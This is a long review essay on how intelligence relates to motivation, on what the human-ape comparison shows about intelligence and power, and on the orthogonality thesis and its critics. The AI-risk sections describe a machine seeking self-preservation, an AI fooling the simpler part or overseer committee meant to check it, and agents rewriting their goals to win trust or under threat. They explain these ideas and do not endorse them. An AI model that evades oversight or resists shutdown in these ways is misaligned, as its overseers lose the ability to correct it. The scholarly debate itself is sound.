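Intelligence correlates only weakly with broad personality traits. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 162,636 people, Jeromy Anglim and colleagues found that general intelligence had a correlation of 0.20 with openness and −0.09 with neuroticism, the two largest among the five main personality traits. With a correlation of 0.20, about 56% of people in the upper half for intelligence are also in the upper half for openness, so someone who knew only a person's IQ could guess very little about what that person enjoys.

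Some of these correlations may come from how the traits are measured. A questionnaire on openness may ask whether people grasp things quickly, which is a question about ability. Ability tests have a similar problem. Burkart and colleagues describe close links between general intelligence and executive functions, the processes people use to control their own thinking. One of these is inhibition, which includes holding back a first impulse. Intelligence researchers count it as part of ability, but a teacher might well call it self-discipline in a pupil.

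A correlation between enjoying ideas and reasoning well does not show what causes what. People who like ideas may read more and so become better at reasoning, or people who reason well may enjoy ideas because they find them easy.

### Hayes's experience-producing drives

The idea that people differ mainly in motivation is old. Bouchard (1996) quotes a letter that Charles Darwin wrote to Francis Galton after reading Galton's book on inherited genius. Darwin wrote that he had always maintained that, apart from fools, men differed little in intellect, "only in zeal and hard work", but that Galton had partly persuaded him otherwise.

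The psychologist Hayes, who had raised a chimpanzee at home with his wife, took this idea further. He proposed that the intelligence we can observe is only the facts and skills that people accumulate by following their inherited drives, a theory that fits Cooper and Zubek's results with rats. If one child takes clocks apart while another watches television, after ten years they will know different things and solve different problems. Hayes even assumed that humans and other animals don't differ in their capacity to learn, although he admitted that this was bold and perhaps impossible to test.

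Hayes used "drive" to mean a tendency to do something whether or not the animal lacks anything, according to Bouchard and Johnson (2020) in *Keith Hayes' Experience-Producing Drives*. A drive needn't involve pleasure or the hope of a reward. Some drives make an animal avoid things, and an animal that avoids too much learns little. Many drives appear at the age when they are useful and fade once the learning is done. Hayes concluded that testing a child's motivation might reveal more about intellectual potential than testing what the child could already do.

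Bouchard and Johnson keep the drives but drop the assumption of equal capacity. Genes affect how quickly people acquire a conditioned blink, for example, and breeders have selected fruit flies for learning. The blink result is good evidence against Hayes, because everyone in the experiment gets the same signals and puffs of air, so how much they like exploring can hardly matter. In Bouchard and Johnson's version, drives and learning ability both affect what people experience and learn. They also apply the idea to personality, interests and values, and regard it more as a framework for building theories than as a theory.

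The best direct evidence they cite comes from a study of children in Mauritius by Adrian Raine and colleagues. At the age of three, some children explored more, talked more to adults and played more with others. This "stimulation seeking" correlated at 0.25 with general intelligence at 11, and the researchers ruled out many possible confounds. IQ at three was only a slightly better predictor of IQ at 11, with a correlation of 0.30. Hayes would have expected something like this, but a quick three-year-old may explore more because exploring rewards them sooner, and the study apparently didn't measure stimulation seeking again at 11. Measuring both traits at both ages would let researchers test whether early exploring predicts later gains in IQ better than early IQ predicts later gains in exploring.

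Much of the other evidence fits both Hayes and the ordinary view, on which people inherit differences in how well their brains learn and reason:

| Finding | If drives differ | If learning ability differs |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated people who grew up in one home have almost uncorrelated IQs as adults | They chose different experiences within the same home | They learned different amounts from the same home |
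| Genetic differences account for more of the variation in IQ as people grow up | Adults choose more of their own experiences | Direct genetic effects grow while the influence of the home fades |
| Programmes that raise children's IQ lose their effect after they end | The children return to activities that suit their drives | The programmes taught test skills without changing the underlying ability |
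| Very many genes affect intelligence, each of them slightly | Many genes influence what people seek out | Many genes influence how the brain works |

Bouchard and Johnson think the fading of the programmes' gains is evidence against models in which a higher IQ leads people into better environments, which then raise it further. If that were the main process, the gains should sustain themselves. This is a fair point, provided the programmes raised intelligence and not just scores.

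The payment experiments don't test Hayes's theory, even though they are about motivation. The drives he describes work over years, by changing what someone has learned before the test begins. A bonus offered on the day of the test comes too late to affect that learning.

A better test would give everyone the same experience. Suppose one of two children in the same town learns 20 new facts a week and the other learns 10. On Hayes's view, both might learn one fact an hour, with the first spending 20 hours a week on things that teach and the second spending 10. On the ordinary view, both might spend 10 hours, with the first learning twice as fast. If both then spent 10 hours on the same lessons, Hayes would expect each to learn 10 facts, while on the ordinary view they would still learn 20 and 10. The lessons would have to be about something unfamiliar to both, because a child who already knows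 more can learn related things faster.

With animals, a researcher could go further by pairing each curious rat with an incurious one and exposing the second to whatever the first chose to explore. If the incurious rats then learned as much, the earlier difference in learning came from their drives. If they learned less, a follower of Hayes could still answer that they hadn't attended to what they encountered. Hayes himself distinguished experience from exposure, arguing that drives affect what an animal notices. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes his theory much harder to refute, since attention can explain any difference that remains. Researchers would have to measure attention separately, perhaps by tracking where the animals look, and see whether it accounts for the whole difference.

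There may also be no single figure for how much of intellect comes from drives. Bouchard and Johnson suggest that drives and learning capacity may multiply each other's effects, which would help explain why a few people produce so much more than everyone else. Ability and drive also multiplied for the foraging birds. Doubling either one raised the weakest bird's catch by 1.5 grubs a day, but doubling both raised it by 4.5, and neither alone accounts for the extra 1.5. How much each matters in a population then depends on how much each varies there. Hayes could be nearly right about children who learn at similar speeds but spend their time very differently, and mostly wrong about children whose school keeps them all equally busy.

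## What the difference between humans and other apes can show

People who expect intelligent machines to become powerful often argue from a comparison between species. Humans are more intelligent than the other apes and control their fate, so, the argument goes, intelligence gives control, and a machine more intelligent than humans would control humans. Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a summary of Bostrom's book of the same name, uses gorillas as the example. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans would come to depend on the machine in the same way. According to the summary, other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains.

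But humans differ from other apes in many ways besides intelligence. They cooperate in large groups, speak, have hands suited to fine work, grow up slowly, and inherit tools and knowledge from earlier generations. Any of these could explain some of the control humans have, and natural selection acted on them and on intelligence together.

Humans are also a single case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a blog post, points out that chimpanzees are sometimes killed by lions and leopards, which are presumably less intelligent. If control increased steadily with intelligence, chimpanzees should have at least a little control over leopards. The post suggests that humans have crossed some qualitative divide. That may be right, but then we need to know what the divide consists of, and language and culture are candidates as well as intelligence.

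The timing also fits badly with an explanation based on intelligence alone. Vinding (2020) notes in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the human leap did not come shortly after the human and chimpanzee lineages split about six million years ago. The writer David Chapman goes further, claiming that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. That is probably too strong, because by 30,000 years ago people had reached the Arctic Ocean, where no chimpanzee has ever lived. But most of the growth in human power came in the last few thousand years, and few people think brains improved much in that time.

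### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children. The chimpanzees lived in African sanctuaries and were ten years old on average, while the orangutans lived at a care centre in Indonesia and averaged six. The children were two and a half, and could talk but were still years away from starting school.

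The researchers wanted to choose between two explanations of human abilities. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should be ahead by about the same amount on every kind of test. If humans have evolved special skills for learning from each other, young children should be ahead only on social tests, and schooling and culture would produce the other differences later.

Each participant spent three to five hours over several days on 16 tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, or pulling in a reward with a stick. The remaining six were about other individuals, such as copying a solution someone had demonstrated, following a person's gaze, or working out what a person was trying to do. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

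| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical world, average** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social world, average** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Others' goals and perceptions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results support special social skills but not a general difference. Chimpanzees and children had equal averages on the physical tests, but they differed greatly on some of them. When a reward was out of reach, 74% of the chimpanzees used a stick to get it, compared with 23% of the children. The children did better on all three tasks that required judging a cause before acting, such as working out from a noise where a reward was hidden. The researchers therefore allow that humans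 may be especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including the thoughts that cause other people's behaviour.

About two-thirds of the children's lead over the chimpanzees in the social average comes from one task, learning from a demonstration, which had only three trials. The task has this much effect because the average weights the three groups of social tests equally.

The equal scores on the physical tests also don't show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees have equal general intelligence. The children were two and a half, with most of their development ahead of them, while many of the chimpanzees were nearly or fully grown. Herrmann and colleagues would attribute the children's later gains to culture, but the scores at this age would be the same if human brains simply took longer to mature.

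Later results raise doubts about how well the tests measure intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and found they did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for a bird. Either all these animals are about equally intelligent, as Macphail would have assumed, or the tests miss much of what makes apes clever. If they miss that, they may also miss a general difference between apes and children.

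### A motive to share

An ape that doesn't copy a demonstration may lack the ability or the interest. Michael Tomasello, who took part in the 2007 study, and other psychologists have proposed that humans evolved both new skills and new motives for what they call shared intentionality. People are able to form joint goals, such as carrying a table together, and want to do so. They also like to share attention and experience for its own sake. A small child will point at an aeroplane just so that someone else looks at it too.

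Some of the results fit this proposal. The chimpanzees gestured to get a hidden reward about as successfully as the children (74% and 72%). But when a person gave them cues to where a reward was, they chose correctly only 63% of the time, compared with 84% for the children. An animal that uses gestures to get things and doesn't expect others to offer help might behave like this, but so might one that wants to cooperate and finds human cues hard to read.

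Herrmann and colleagues measured one kind of motivation by recording how readily each participant approached unfamiliar objects, people and rewards. The apes were bolder or more interested than the children. Bolder apes did better on the physical tests, but boldness was unrelated to their social scores. So wariness of the test is unlikely to explain why the apes did badly on the social tasks. This doesn't rule out a difference in social motivation, because an ape can be very interested in a new toy without wanting to share that interest with anyone.

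If Tomasello is right, the motive to share attention is part of what made humans different from other apes, so a researcher can't treat it as a confound and remove it. A chimpanzee with human reasoning but no wish to share attention would lack something human children use to learn almost everything else.

Closely related apes also differ in both ability and temperament. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran and Bornean orangutans in zoos. The Sumatrans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better, but they were also more cautious, less rough and better at controlling their impulses. *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* describes bonobos as shyer of new things than chimpanzees, more tolerant of others at meals, and much less frequent users of tools. Comparing even these two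 species, whose common ancestor lived about two million years ago, therefore does not isolate differences in intelligence.

### People with the same brains and different cultures

Intelligence differs much less between human groups than between humans and other apes. In *The cultural niche* (2011), Boyd, Richerson and Henrich compare human groups to argue that humans owe their success mainly to learning from each other. Steven Pinker, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides instead think people succeed by reasoning about cause and effect and improvising solutions to new problems, with social learning as a useful addition.

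Boyd and colleagues ask the reader to imagine being stranded on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. To survive there, a person would need clothes sewn from autumn caribou skins, a snow house, a lamp that burns seal fat, and a harpoon to catch seals at their breathing holes. The Netsilik Inuit have lived there for almost a thousand years. Sir John Franklin's expedition had two well-equipped ships and a large library, but it became stuck in the ice there in 1846, and every member died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived in 1903, sought out the Netsilik, learned from them how to dress, hunt and drive dogs, and survived two winters.

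Franklin's men were presumably as intelligent as the Netsilik and lacked only the Netsilik's knowledge. The comparison with Amundsen is less conclusive, because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had only six. That comparison also suggests that motivation matters to culture, since Amundsen wanted to learn from the people who lived there.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland provide a better natural experiment. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears, and bows and arrows, but no longer had them and couldn't make them, and the population fell. In about 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and the population grew again. Nothing suggests that their intelligence fell in the 1820s or rose in 1862. The epidemic changed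 more than culture, because it also left fewer people to hunt and teach, but the return of the tools came close to changing culture alone.

These cases show how much culture matters to people who already have human brains, but not that it would help a chimpanzee as much. Herrmann's apes had grown up in close contact with their human caregivers and still learned almost nothing from demonstrations. Boyd and colleagues think the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but they claim this isn't enough to explain human success.

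### Why other apes did not build up a culture

If culture is so useful, we need to explain why other apes did not develop it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that selection on chimpanzees hardly favored it, because a chimpanzee's success depends very little on making technology, doing science or accumulating knowledge. Human intelligence is extremely good for groups, but selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know. There may therefore be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at these things but that selection did not favor. On this view, chimpanzees' lack of technology is evidence of what they evolved to do, and much weaker evidence of how close they are to being able to do something else.

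In a discussion with Yudkowsky about the speed of AI progress, Christiano argued that AI will probably become useful more gradually than human ancestors did, because developers aim at usefulness all along. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees are not very useful because their abilities are not general. Human brains evolved for tasks like chipping flint and outwitting other humans, yet people went on to build nuclear plants. Natural selection can add only a modest number of genes in the time available, so a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must be able to improve ability in many fields at once. He added that people also needed some new ways of thinking that required no change to the brain, which seems to allow culture a large role.

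Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, thinks the small change let humans pass on much more of what they learned. In most animals, what an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only genes reach the next generation. Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution updates once. If culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Individual brains could therefore improve gradually while human power rose sharply. Pope argues that AI training has no similar bottleneck, so the human leap gives no reason to expect a similar one in machines.

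The figure of 100,000 deserves little weight because it treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, though the general point doesn't depend on it. But *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* offers a different history, in which human ancestors were already passing on as much knowledge as was useful to them, until some other change, possibly greater intelligence, made it useful to pass on more.

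In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo assesses Christiano's argument and gives three possible main reasons why chimpanzees lack advanced cultural skills, such as language and teaching: the skills are of little use to a species without human levels of general and social ability (40% likely), selection did not favour them directly (45%), or they are too complex for such a species to acquire (15%). He calls these figures very rough, but the first and third reasons together have a slight majority, at 55%. In both, advanced cultural skills could develop only after other abilities, including general intelligence.

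A simple model shows why it is hard to say whether intelligence or motivation came first. In it, one person invents a skill and teaches it to one pupil, who teaches it to another, and so on. To learn the skill, a pupil must both pay attention, which depends on motivation, and follow the lesson, which depends on ability. The chance of learning is therefore the chance of paying attention multiplied by the chance of following the lesson. The fourth column below shows the average number of people, including the inventor, who have the skill before the chain breaks. The last column assumes that each person teaches two pupils and shows how many of the two learn it on average.

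| Follows the lesson | Pays attention | Learns the skill | People in the chain | Successful pupils out of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 95% | 60% | 57% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 95% | 57% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 10.3 | 1.8 |

With one pupil each, better ability or better attention alone adds less than one person to the chain, but both together make it more than six times as long. With two pupils each, either improvement alone raises the average above one, so the skill tends to spread through the population when before it would have died out. A small gain in intelligence could therefore have started human culture, as Yudkowsky's argument suggests, and so could a small gain in the wish to learn from others. Modern humans are in the bottom row, but we can't tell from that which improvement came first.

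### Raising one ape's intelligence

No two species differ only in intelligence, so people often use a thought experiment. They ask whether one ape would come to control the others if it became much more intelligent and nothing else about it changed.

On Woodward's account of intervention, this question has an answer only if we can describe a change, even one nobody could carry out, that would affect the ape's behaviour only through its intelligence. The obvious methods don't qualify. A larger brain uses more energy, and in guppies it came with greater boldness. Training with treats can change what an ape wants as well as what it can do. A drug that sharpens an ape's attention might also make it less afraid.

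Suppose we found a change that directly affected only an ape's intelligence. Becoming more intelligent might still change the ape's motives, which would also affect its behaviour. The total effect of the change includes any difference in behaviour that comes about through the motives. The direct effect is the difference that would remain if a second intervention kept the motives fixed. People who say "everything else equal" are asking about the direct effect, so they must be able to say what keeping the motives fixed would mean.

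Some changes in intelligence are easy to separate from changes in motivation. Suppose a low-ranking chimpanzee finds a banana while a stronger one is sitting nearby. It values a banana at 1 and a beating at −3. If it takes the banana now, it eats at once and the stronger chimpanzee beats it on the next step. If it waits, the stronger chimpanzee leaves and it can eat safely on the third step. A chimpanzee that plans one step ahead foresees only the banana, takes it, and ends up with −2. One that plans three steps ahead waits and ends up with 1. Both animals value bananas and beatings the same, so the whole difference comes from planning.

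Here the extra intelligence gets the chimpanzee a meal but no power over anyone. If the chimpanzee also valued high rank, the same foresight might help it choose allies and rise. So the direct effect of intelligence is definite for a given set of motives but differs between sets, as it did for the animal that opened boxes.

For other changes, nobody can say what "the same motives" would be. A chimpanzee might like the company of others who groom it, and then become able to understand why they do so. It realises that some are fond of it and others only want a share of its food. If it wanted grooming all along, it should keep all these companions, but if it wanted affection, it should leave the ones who only want food. Its past choices fit either motive, because it had never told the two apart. We can't keep its motive the same until we decide which it was, and there may be nothing in its brain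 that settles this.

This goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which an observer couldn't tell from behaviour which motive an agent had. Here the agent may not have had one motive rather than the other. A new concept can also make a new want possible. A chimpanzee that comes to understand death might want to be remembered after it dies, a wish it couldn't meaningfully have had or lacked before.

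An engineer could avoid the difficulty by stipulating what the motive is. If a program gets its reward from a counter that records each act of grooming, and the way the counter works doesn't change, then the motive stays the same whatever else the program learns. But that stipulation chooses one of the two readings. In a chimpanzee, what counts as good company probably depends on the same learning and perception that the change would improve, so there is no separate counter that could be kept the same.

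The thought experiment also gives human reasoning to only one ape, while the comparison with humans is between populations. That chimpanzee would have nobody to teach it a language or how to make a bow. Franklin's men failed to survive in the Arctic even with human intelligence, each other's help and a library. The chimpanzee might find more food and avoid more fights, but nothing in human history suggests that it would take over the forest.

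### What follows for more intelligent agents

The comparison between humans and other apes shows that a species combining high intelligence with language, skilled hands, close cooperation and accumulated knowledge gained control over species that lacked this combination. It supports only a weaker claim about intelligence itself, that intelligence probably helped make the other traits possible and became very powerful once they were present. It gives no estimate of how much control an agent without those traits would gain from a given rise in intelligence.

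This doesn't refute the argument about machines, because a machine might acquire the rest of the package in some other way. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with much of what Franklin's men and the lone chimpanzee lacked. Copies of one program might also cooperate more closely than people do. If a machine had all of that, it would matter less which part of the package had done most for humans. But the human package also included motives, and a machine with the other traits wouldn't necessarily have them. The computer scientist Yann LeCun cites orangutans as clever animals with little wish to dominate, but they also lack most of the other traits, so they can't settle whether a machine with those traits would have the motives too.

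## The orthogonality thesis and its critics

Whether a machine with human abilities would also have human motives depends partly on which combinations of intelligence and motivation are possible. The best-known answer is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom stated in 2012: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, and each point on this graph stands for a possible agent with some level of intelligence and some final goal. Bostrom then qualifies the claim, saying that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go together with "more or less any final goal".

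The words "more or less" allow for exceptions, such as a clever mind that wants to be stupid. Bostrom adds that an agent may not really have a goal unless the goal is connected to how it makes decisions, and that this connection may require some intelligence. "In principle" means only that the agent is logically possible. The thesis covers only final goals. Bostrom argues separately that agents with very different final goals would often pursue the same instrumental ones, such as staying in existence.

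Nick Bostrom's examples are machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maker has become the standard example.

### Three claims that share a name

People use "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims. The weak form is that a highly intelligent agent with almost any goal could exist. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page by Yudkowsky and others, adds a strong form, in which an agent with an odd goal need not be complicated, inefficient or defective, and faces no difficulty beyond achieving the goal.

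Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, and we would still eat. According to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as we would be. It would be false if the agent could keep its goal only by failing to notice how pointless paperclips are, and if that failure limited its intelligence. Goals that nobody could achieve for any payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even, don't count against it.

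The remaining claim is statistical. It is that in the agents people actually build, or that evolution produces, intelligence and goals will be unrelated.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Weak form: a highly intelligent agent with almost any goal could exist | A wide range of goals that no highly intelligent agent could have |
| Strong form: an odd goal adds no difficulty of its own | An achievable goal that makes any agent that has it worse at planning or predicting |
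| Statistical claim: intelligence and goals are unrelated in actual agents | A tendency for more intelligent agents to have different goals |

Evidence about evolution bears mainly on the statistical claim. If every clever animal were curious, that would refute it for animals. It would hardly affect the weak form, because a clever agent without curiosity might be possible even if evolution never produced one, just as propellers work although no bird has one.

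*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts this distinction. It grants that pure reason can't force a goal on a mind, and limits its claim to agents that survive and compete. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* similarly argues that an AI that spends no resources making paperclips will get better at surviving than one that does, and will eventually displace it. On this view, an AI's initial goal is unstable and won't last.

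Suppose two AIs start with equal resources and can double them every year, but each year one of them spends a tenth of its resources on paperclips before doubling the rest. After ten years it has about 26% of the total, and after fifty years about 0.5%. The paperclip maker loses the competition, but it could still exist. An AI that understood the competition could put everything into growth and make its paperclips later.

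A common argument for the weak form is that the range of possible minds is enormous, so for any goal we can name, some possible mind must have it. Yudkowsky and his co-authors concede that this argument is very general, and they consider the objection that it would equally support the possibility of minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. They reply that nothing suggests an odd goal would handicap a mind as a false belief does. Believing that 2 + 2 = 5 would make a machine miscount its paperclips, but preferring paperclips to people need not impair its counting, because a machine can predict what will happen without judging which outcome is better.

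In comments on the Arbital page, Christiano called 99% confidence in the thesis far too high if it covers the most efficient agents that could exist. He suggested that caring about their own sensory input might be the only goal developers can reliably train into powerful systems, or that systems that simply want to spread might have a basic advantage. He thought human values were more likely than paperclips to be among the goals that don't work, so it would probably be bad news if the thesis were false.

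### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) defends a narrower version of the thesis. He writes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. He excludes these, along with goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He doesn't argue separately for less intelligent agents, since one can always reduce an agent's intelligence.

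He begins with ideal agents such as AIXI, a mathematical construction by Marcus Hutter that always chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI would get the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Its definition works with any reward signal, and one can design a signal that rewards progress towards any measurable goal, such as making paperclips or feeding the hungry.

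However, AIXI can only have goals about its own input. According to Arbital, changing the design to make it pursue the creation of diamonds in the world would not be easy. If AIXI could produce its reward signal without making paperclips, it would. So the example shows that a perfect reward-seeker would make paperclips as long as that was the best way to get reward, which is a slightly weaker claim than that it could want paperclips.

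No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong next asks what could exist in our universe. He imagines asking something like AIXI, with its physically impossible resources, to design a real machine that pursues a given goal. If it could succeed, such a machine is physically possible.

Anyone who denies the thesis must hold that this designer would fail for some goal. According to Armstrong, they must also believe that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive to build an effective agent with that goal would fail, as would any alien society. They must believe that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce such an agent, and that even a rich society that badly wanted to achieve the goal itself could not do so.

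This list is less powerful than it looks, because most of it follows from a single claim, that no effective agent with the goal can exist in the real world. Anyone who believes that will accept the rest. The case of a society pursuing the goal is harder to dismiss, because people who are paid or threatened will work hard and cleverly for almost anything. But they want to be paid or to stay alive, and the odd goal is only a means to that.

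Armstrong answers by turning instrumental goals into final ones. A man with a gun to his head may do whatever the gunman orders without becoming any less intelligent. Armstrong combines the two roles in one program, in which a simple part measures progress towards a goal and punishes the intelligent part when there is too little. The program as a whole then pursues that goal, whatever the intelligent part's own goals are. Armstrong adds other ways to widen the range of goals, such as copying those of any human who ever lived, or building an agent whose only aim is to thwart another. He concludes that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can give it almost any goal a human could understand.

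This arrangement could fail if the clever part learned to fool the simple one. Armstrong proposes a similar arrangement for superintelligent machines, with a committee of human-level AIs as overseers, and accepts that it fails if the machine can trick any overseer.

His better argument about such machines uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what a policy would lead to. If an oracle were connected to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips, the AI could query it about the outcome of each option and choose the one that yields the most paperclips. Together, the two would be a superintelligent paperclip maker. Anyone who denies this must hold that nobody could build an oracle, or that only agents with certain goals can be generally good at prediction.

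Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for superintelligent machines that people might build. The machines might all end up with one of a few goals, or people might be unable to give them large categories of goals. He thinks the first is very unlikely, because designers who saw it coming would try to prevent it, and nearly all of them would have to fail. He finds the second more plausible, and he doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could build.

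### Whether the case for AI risk uses two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence, but object to its use in the usual argument that AI could end humanity. They reconstruct that argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. In their view, the claim about control needs general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals, while the claim about goals is true only of instrumental intelligence. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

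Müller and Cannon argue that a machine has to look beyond its task to become dangerous. A chess program has no information about anything outside the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to work out that it depends on electricity, or that its opponent is a person it could bribe. People who warn of AI risk suppose that a hugely improved program for the board game Go could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but apparently not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They see no reason why a program that can work out what is relevant to winning would stop before reflecting on whether to pursue that goal.

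The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent machine could consider any thought a human could, but would not necessarily accept it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. Similarly, an agent that cares only about winning at Go can consider the idea that killing all humans is bad in itself, and reject it. If the killing made no difference to its games, the agent would assign it a value of exactly zero.

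Häggström makes a similar argument about reflection on goals. An agent that wonders whether making paperclips is the best goal needs a standard for comparing goals, and its only standard is how many paperclips each would lead to. Switching to protecting ecosystems would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so the agent keeps its goal. He suggests that humans change their goals more easily because they don't clearly know what they want.

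If this is right, an agent can consider much more than its task and still judge everything by one fixed goal, so intelligence can mean the same thing in both premises. But the reply works only for agents that have a fixed goal. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine couldn't outgrow its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been paperclips but something like "paperclips until I find a worthier goal". He admits this is a bit circular, because it assumes stable final goals are possible. The chimpanzee that had never distinguished grooming from affection has no fixed goal to judge by, and its goals might well change as it understood more, so Müller and Cannon's description fits agents like it better.

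### Agents that gain by changing their goals

Even an agent with a fixed goal can have a reason to give it up. Bostrom mentions an agent that wants to become the kind of agent that values compassion, and one that saves memory by deleting a part of its goal that will almost never matter. An agent might also change its goal so that others will trust it, a possibility that Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström examine in detail in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020).

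One of their examples, with invented figures added, involves a machine that wants only paperclips and could make ten more with Alice's help. It promises her a reward that would leave it with four fewer paperclips. But once she has helped, it would do better to keep the reward. Alice can see this, so she refuses and the machine gains nothing. Suppose the machine first changes its goal so that breaking a promise is as bad for it as losing five paperclips, and lets Alice inspect the change. She now trusts it and helps. It gives her the reward and ends up six paperclips ahead, so the change was worthwhile even by its old goal.

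In one stranger case, a machine that wants green paperclips and expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips, so that its enemies would make them to hurt it. In another, from Häggström, a more powerful AI orders a paperclip maker to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. The powerful AI will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the paperclip maker obeys, but will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across if it refuses. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the paperclip maker changes its goal.

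In cases like these, a machine has reason to change its goal only if the change serves the old one, other agents' behaviour matters, and those agents can at least partly observe the new goal. The last condition is demanding because Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that other agents can't identify the goal from the machine's behaviour without further assumptions, so they might have to inspect its code.

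Miller and colleagues think that how much a machine changes its goals depends on its rivals. A machine far more powerful than everyone else has no need to change them. One that faces a few powerful agents will probably change them somewhat, and the changes will depend on its intelligence, because a cleverer machine better understands what it could gain. If many equally advanced machines compete for barely enough resources to survive, each may give up almost all of its original goal for one that makes others treat it well, and they might all end up with nearly the same goals.

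Miller and colleagues therefore distinguish two versions of the thesis. The first holds that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any goal in every environment, and the second that each such combination is possible in at least one environment. They offer their cases as counterexamples only to the first, which they call the strong version. Yudkowsky's strong form is a different claim, about difficulty. Even Miller and colleagues' strong version may hold if it is only about what can exist for a moment, because the machines in these cases start out with the old goal but don't keep it.

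### The objection from moral truth

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. Some of them object to the orthogonality thesis because they think a sufficiently rational agent would see what is right and do it. Armstrong mentions the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of others or contradict itself. A realist can add that a machine able to master mathematics would be unlikely to miss something as plain as the fact that suffering is bad.

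Bostrom discusses a related example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, and so highly intelligent in the thesis's sense. In the same way, an agent could be superb at finding means to its ends but lack whatever else it takes to grasp moral truth.

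A moral realist may feel that defining intelligence as capability makes the thesis true by definition, but a narrower definition wouldn't make a machine any less capable. Arbital gives the example of a paperclip maker that can build structures around stars to capture their energy. It could still build them if people refused to call it intelligent because of its goal.

According to Häggström, the objection holds only if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it. Someone who assigned a 60% probability to the first condition, and to each of the others given the ones before it, would assign about 22% to all three together. Häggström is sceptical that all three hold, but he accepts that if they do, most of his reasoning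 about fixed goals fails.

The idea that moral knowledge compels action conflicts with Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if moral beliefs do motivate action, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them, or could be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs.

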